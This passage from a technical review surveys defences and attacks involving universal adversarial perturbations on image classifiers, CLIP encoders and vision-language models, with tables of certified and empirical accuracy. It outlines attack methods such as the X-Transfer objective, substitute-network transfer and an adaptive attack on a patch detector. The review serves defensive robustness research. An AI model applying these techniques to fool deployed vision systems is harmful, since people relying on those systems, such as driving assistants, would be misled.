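Other results suggest that low certified accuracy reflects loose bounds more than weak networks. Zeng and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 0.33% for an undefended network at ε = 16, yet three universal attacks left it with at least 98.6% accuracy. (Their table gives the dataset as CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy of 99% on a small network suggests MNIST.) A network trained with interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 95.66% in the same test, and its accuracy under attack was almost identical. Melis and colleagues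 saw the same pattern with per-image perturbations. Their PGD-trained MNIST network kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a complete verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

Network size also matters, because bounds loosen as networks grow. On MNIST at ε = 8, Zeng and colleagues certified 63% for their smallest ordinarily trained network and 0% for their largest. The clean accuracies of the three adversarially trained networks in the table match published results for Wide ResNets, which are much larger than the seven-layer network that Xu and Singh used for CITRUS. If Xu and Singh did certify Wide ResNets, part of the gap between 39.88% and 1.51% comes from network size rather than training.

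A defender who needs accuracy more than proof would probably do better with adversarial training. The CITRUS network's accuracy under attack is unlikely to be above its clean accuracy of 63.12%, which is 32 points below the class-wise network's accuracy under the attack that Benz and colleagues used. But no future attack within the budget can push the CITRUS network below 39.88% on that test set, whereas a better attack might lower the class-wise network's accuracy by almost any amount.

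### Per-image certificates in 2026

Certified training has continued to improve, although recent work has concentrated on per-image perturbations. The resulting certificates also hold for universal perturbations of the same size. Melis and colleagues train a network to match the class probabilities of an adversarially trained "teacher", even on perturbed images, and add an interval loss so that a verifier can check the result. They call the method AD-CERT. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), also learns from a teacher but matches its internal features. The figures for all three methods below come from Melis and colleagues' comparison:

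| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2: clean | CIFAR-10, ε = 2: certified | CIFAR-10, ε = 8: clean | CIFAR-10, ε = 8: certified | TinyImageNet, ε = 1: clean | TinyImageNet, ε = 1: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% | 25.69% | 18.18% |

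On TinyImageNet, both teacher-based methods now beat CITRUS on both clean and certified accuracy, even though their certificates hold against a stronger attacker. CITRUS keeps its lead on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, and at ε = 8 it still has by far the highest clean accuracy. However, the verifiers differ. Melis and colleagues used a complete one, and a better verifier might raise the CITRUS figures.

AD-CERT also shows that training for provable robustness can leave only a small gap between tests and proofs. Its CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true accuracy against per-image attacks is known to within a percentage point. The teacher network had 42% accuracy under AutoAttack but near-zero certified accuracy.

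SortNet, which has the highest certified accuracy in the table at ε = 8, is a Lipschitz network, meaning that its layers limit how much a perturbation can change the class scores. If a perturbation of size r can change each score by at most r, any image whose true class scores more than 2r above every other class provably keeps its label, without any search. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that adding computer-generated training images raised certified accuracy by up to eight points, and that in one study each doubling of the training set added about five points. The best measured accuracy under per-image attack on CIFAR-10 is far higher, at 74%, but it is not certified. Reaching that accuracy took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

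### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks that are too large for verifiers. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. A small perturbation can only slightly change how often each label wins, so a clear winner stays the winner. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, if the true class wins with probability p above one half, the label cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

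σ × z(p)

where z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9, z is 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.25 (64 brightness levels) protects against perturbations up to a length of 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The guarantee covers every perturbation of that length, including universal patterns. Hong, Wang and Hong (2022) extended the method in *UniCR* to any continuous noise distribution and many ways of measuring a perturbation's size. They also attacked their smoothed classifier with universal patterns and other perturbations, and none of the attacks succeeded. The guarantee is statistical, since the defender estimates p from a sample of noisy copies. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times for every image.

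Universal perturbations are long by this measure because they can change every pixel. A CIFAR-10 pattern with ε = 8 can reach a length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. To cover it with σ = 0.5, the classifier would have to pick the true class on 99.97% of noisy copies. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 and 12.5% at 2.0. If these radii are Euclidean, as is usual with Gaussian noise, the first covers universal patterns up to about ε = 3 and the second up to about ε = 9. CITRUS's 39.88% at ε = 8 is therefore a much stronger guarantee on small images. On ImageNet, where the relational verifiers do not work, the 2026 paper's method certified 32.7% at a radius of 1.5. That covers every pattern up to about ε = 1, a tenth of the usual universal budget.

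Certification now takes less computing power. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) ran its method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and certified 77.0% of CIFAR-10 images against perturbations whose absolute changes total at most 3. The absolute changes in a universal pattern with ε = 8 can total 96.

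## Does resistance carry over to patches, per-image attacks and newer models?

Resistance to universal perturbations carries over only partly. Networks trained against them also resist per-image attacks to some degree, but much less than networks trained on per-image perturbations. A network that resists faint changes across the whole picture may still fail against a patch, which can change one region by any amount. Researchers have tested the defences almost entirely on convolutional networks, but newer models are vulnerable too. In 2025, a single pattern reduced the accuracy of nine CLIP models by an average of three-quarters.

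### A trade-off on street scenes

The clearest trade-off comes from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. Mummadi and colleagues used a semantic segmentation network, which gives every pixel a class such as "road" or "pedestrian", so an attacker has to change the classes of many pixels in each picture.

In one demanding attack, the perturbation had to make the network output the class map of a particular street scene, whatever the input image. The attack succeeded if an average of 95% of pixels matched that map. The result recorded for each network was the smallest perturbation budget found to achieve this.

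Mummadi and colleagues measured clean performance by intersection over union, which for each class is the area where prediction and truth agree, divided by the total area the two cover. The original network averaged 49.3% across classes. The researchers then chose one version of standard adversarial training and one of shared training, which computes one perturbation per group of images. Both versions averaged about 45%.

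| Training | Per-image attack, chosen scene | Universal attack, chosen scene | Universal attack, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Standard adversarial training | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Shared adversarial training | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

The figures are the smallest perturbation budgets at which attacks succeeded, so higher is better. The "about 3" is calculated from the reported fourfold increase in the threshold under standard adversarial training. Compared with standard adversarial training, shared training nearly doubled the universal threshold but nearly halved the per-image one. The network was still about twice as resistant to per-image attacks as one given ordinary training.

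Standard training used a budget of 8 and weighted clean and perturbed images equally, while shared training used groups of five images, a budget of 30 and a 70% weight on perturbed images. Because of these differences, the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing perturbations, though it is fair to a defender who cares about clean performance. All the thresholds are upper bounds, and the universal ones come from only 16 test images.

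For a defender who may face both attacks, standard training looks like the better choice here. A universal perturbation of 62.5 is a quarter of the full brightness range and easy to see, so raising the threshold to 111.7 adds little protection. The fall from 11 to 5.9 matters more, because people can easily miss changes of that size.

### Why a universal pattern can only add

According to Mummadi and colleagues, the trade-off arises because a per-image attacker can erase details as well as add them, while a universal attacker can only add them.

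Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 110, which makes a faint edge. A per-image attacker with a budget of 5 raises the first to 105, lowers the second to 105 and removes the edge. A universal pattern that makes the same two changes has different effects on different pictures:

| Original values | Values with the pattern | Edge before | Edge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110 | 105, 105 | 10 | 0 |
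| 110, 100 | 115, 95 | 10 | 20 |
| 100, 100 | 105, 95 | 0 | 10 |

An edge in the pattern erases an edge in the picture only if the two are opposite and happen to line up exactly. Otherwise it strengthens an existing edge or creates a new one.

In the example Mummadi and colleagues show, the per-image perturbation weakened the edges of windowsills and added some vegetation from the target scene. The universal perturbation contained stronger features of the target scene. A perturbation shared by several training images, like a universal one, has difficulty erasing details. Training on shared perturbations therefore mostly teaches a network to ignore added structure, which helps less against an attacker who can also erase details. This explanation is plausible, but Mummadi and colleagues did not measure resistance to adding and erasing separately.

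### Some per-image resistance on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues report a more favourable result in an appendix. They attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with per-image perturbations, with full knowledge of the weights. The stronger attack was PGD with 20 steps of size 2.

| Training | Accuracy under universal attack | Accuracy under one-step per-image attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
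| Ordinary | 9.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, one step | 51.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, PGD | 86.1% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| Universal, sign rule | 91.8% | 37.3% | 17.2% |
| Universal, Adam | 91.6% | – | 2.57% |

Universal adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 17.2%, although the network was never trained on perturbations made for a single image. One-step per-image training, which needs about as much computation, did not raise accuracy under the same attack. On Cityscapes, training on shared perturbations also gave part of the resistance that per-image training gives.

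The last two rows show that universal resistance is a poor predictor of per-image resistance. The two networks differ only in the rule that updated the perturbation during training. Their accuracy under universal attack is almost identical, but one is nearly seven times as accurate as the other under PGD. This may be because the sign rule can reverse the whole pattern within two batches, so the network may train on more varied perturbations.

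Universal training could also help an attacker. Shafahi and colleagues found that per-image perturbations computed on a universally trained network reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 22.0%, while those computed on a PGD-trained network left it at 77.4%. An attacker who cannot see the target's weights could therefore train a substitute network against universal perturbations, compute per-image perturbations on it and use them against the target.

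### Patches and the limits of a pixel budget

An adversarial patch replaces the pixels in one region of a picture and leaves the rest unchanged. It is universal if the same patch works on many pictures. Resistance within a per-pixel budget of ε = 8 or 10 does not guarantee resistance to patches, because a white patch over a black surface changes pixel values by 255. A budget of 255 would include every patch but would also let the attacker replace the whole picture, so patch attacks need a limit on area instead.

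Pérolat and colleagues tested their game-based training on round patches. On CIFAR-100, the patch's diameter was 0.4 times the image's width, so it covered about 13% of the image. On ImageNet, the diameter was 0.5 times the width, covering about 20%.

The patch could appear anywhere, so the attacker needed a design that worked in many positions. At each step, the attack placed the patch at random positions, angles and sizes, computed the gradient through this placement and adjusted the patch to raise the average loss. It also pushed the network towards a fixed class, such as "toaster". Each round used 10,000 steps on batches of 100 images. The classifier then trained on the growing collection of past patches, as in fictitious play with ordinary universal perturbations.

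On CIFAR-100, game-based training gave slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training but higher accuracy under patch attack. It also improved resistance considerably for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The paper presents these results as curves. Pérolat and colleagues compared the method only with ordinary training because they knew of no other defence against patches in 2018. As in their other experiments, they generated the test patches with the same algorithm as the training patches.

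Two defences discussed earlier also apply to patches. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher designed meta adversarial training to defend against them, and Democratic Training protected networks against universal patches computed before the repair.

### Detecting a patch

Another approach is to raise an alarm when a picture contains a patch. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, look for the dense clusters of activity that a patch causes in a network's first layer. Their detector works as follows:

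1. Add up the outputs of the layer's filters to get one activity map.
2. Mark every position whose activity is above a threshold, and repeat this for 20 thresholds from 0 to 95% of the maximum.
3. Group neighbouring marked positions into clusters at each threshold.
4. Record the number of marked positions, the number of clusters and two measures of how spread out they are.
5. Pass these figures to a small network that decides whether the picture contains a patch.

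Earlier detectors used a single threshold, so an attacker could design a patch to stay just below it. To evade this detector, a patch has to look normal at many thresholds at once.

The tests with shared patches were on object detection, where a network finds people and things in a picture. The attack detector had trained on a different patch from the one in the test. For patches that hid an object, it correctly classified 90.2% of pictures as clean or attacked on one dataset and 86.1% on another. Guessing would give about 50% if clean and attacked pictures were equally common.

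On ImageNet classification the figure was 96.7%, but Byrd Victorica and colleagues computed each patch for a single image. Per-image attacks are a harder test of a classifier's accuracy than universal ones. This isn't true for a detector, because a universal patch may cause different activity in the first layer, and the per-image patches were not designed to evade detection. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about universal patches on classifiers.

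They also tested an adaptive attack, again only on object detection, that minimised a weighted sum of the original attack loss and the patch detector's score. As the weight on that score grew, the patch's ability to fool the object detector fell faster than the rate at which the patch was detected. Even when the patch is detected, the system still lacks a correct label for the image.

### Self-supervised encoders and vision transformers

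Many recent classifiers start from an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features. Self-supervised encoders learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by giving two altered copies of the same picture similar features. A simple classifier then learns to predict labels from these features. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised methods with ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, using public encoders with no added defence.

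*Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* gives the full results. It also covers vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and compare them all with each other instead of sliding filters across it. The table includes the average over 16 universal attacks and the result for FG-UAP, one of the strongest.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Average under 16 universal attacks | Accuracy under FG-UAP |
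|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 47.8% | 3.1% |
| MoCo v3 | Small transformer | 73.2% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| DINO | Small transformer | 77.0% | 46.1% | 3.5% |
| DINO | Larger transformer | 78.0% | 48.2% | 6.8% |
| DINOv2 | Larger transformer | 84.4% | 45.7% | 1.6% |
| MAE | Transformer | 83.6% | 43.6% | 1.6% |

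Most of the self-supervised encoders look more resistant than the supervised one, judging by the averages. Moving to a transformer helped DINO and hurt MoCo v3, so the newer architecture is not safer by default. But a ten-point difference in the average matters little, because an attacker would use the strongest attack available, and FG-UAP left every encoder in the table below 7%.

The averages are also hard to compare between architectures. Several attacks were designed for convolutional networks and hardly affect transformers even after adaptation. Three versions of Fast Feature Fool, for example, left the larger DINO transformer at 77.5%, almost its clean accuracy. The singular-vector attack, by contrast, left all seven transformers at exactly 0.10% but the ResNets at 62% to 69%. With 1,000 equally common classes, 0.10% is the score of a classifier that gives every picture the same label.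 The attack may be that strong, but seven identical results could also come from a numerical fault.

Fine-tuning an encoder on a new task does not reliably remove its weakness to universal perturbations. Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned the eight ResNet-50 encoders on other datasets and compared their losses under attack with those on ImageNet. The encoders ranked in much the same order under universal attacks (rank correlation 0.88), but not under per-image attacks (0.12). With only eight encoders, these correlations are uncertain, but they suggest that a public encoder keeps much of its weakness to universal perturbations after fine-tuning.

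### One pattern for many CLIP models

CLIP is a model trained on pictures and captions. To classify a picture, it turns the picture and a short description of each class into lists of numbers, then picks the description whose list is most similar to the picture's. It can use new classes without retraining, which is called zero-shot classification.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one pattern that would work on CLIP models the attacker had never seen. Their attack lowers the similarity between the encoder's output for a clean picture and its output for the perturbed one:

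minimise over δ the average of similarity(f(x + δ), f(x))

Here f is the encoder. The attack needs no labels or list of classes. It used 16 of 64 public encoders at each step, with priority given to encoders that the current pattern had not yet fooled and those rarely selected before. The budget was ε = 12.

Across nine other CLIP encoders and eight datasets, the pattern removed an average of 75.6% of clean accuracy, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier universal attack. On ImageNet it removed 63.4%, so an encoder with 70% clean accuracy would fall to about 26%.

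Variety among the encoders seems to explain most of the improvement. A pattern made on a single encoder caused a loss of 48.4%, compared with 69.2% for one made with a pool of 16. When encoders were chosen from that pool at random, the loss was still 66.9%. The attacker never used the nine target models, so a direct attack on one of them could do more damage.

Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on CLIP encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned with adversarial training. Perturbations with a penalty on Euclidean length, and patches, were more effective against these encoders than perturbations with a fixed pixel budget. So the training mainly helped the encoders resist the kind of change it had used.

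### Defences for CLIP

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides defences for vision-language models into those that change the weights during training, those that adapt the weights while the model is in use, and those that clean the input without changing the weights. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) gives examples of the first and third kinds. The first includes TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial images using class descriptions. The third includes TTC, which adds a second perturbation to move the image's features away from where the attack pushed them, and ET3, which applies a light transformation to the input.

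The same paper defines the attack as a perturbation made for a given picture. A model that resists such attacks also resists universal perturbations of the same size, but universal attacks can use much larger budgets than per-image tests. For example, the CLIP models in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* were trained and tested against attacks at ε = 1, while *X-Transfer Attacks* uses ε = 12. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) lists several universal attacks on CLIP in its review of earlier work. Testing current defences at ε = 12, with a universal perturbation computed against the defended model, would be more informative than another per-image test at a small budget.

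Some universal attacks target models that write text, so their success rates do not measure how well they would fool a classifier. Huang and colleagues added their pattern to pictures shown to four large vision-language models. It lowered the similarity between the models' captions of everyday photographs and human captions by 29% to 64%, as measured by a standard type of similarity score. On questions about pictures, it lowered accuracy by 4% to 67%, depending on the model and dataset. *CaptionFool* (2026) presents another universal attack on captioning models. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* tested patches on models that gave driving recommendations in a simulator. Patches made for one model kept 73% to 91% of their success on others, and models that shared a CLIP-type encoder were especially vulnerable to patches made for each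 other. A classifier built on the same encoder may have the same weakness.

### Defences without a test on newer networks

The Jacobian penalty has the narrowest evidence, since its tests against universal attacks used LeNet and small greyscale images. CITRUS, the certified training method, used a seven-layer convolutional network. Class-wise universal training was tested on larger convolutional networks, but only with ten ImageNet classes or small images.

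Game-based training, universal adversarial training, shared adversarial training and feature regeneration have all worked in tests on large convolutional networks, but none of those tests included a transformer or CLIP. Feature regeneration would need changes to work on a transformer, because it ranks and repairs convolutional filters.

Standard per-image training has the best evidence on transformers, which comes from the Swin-L in Reznik and colleagues' comparison. That evidence only goes up to ε = 4 and does not cover patches.
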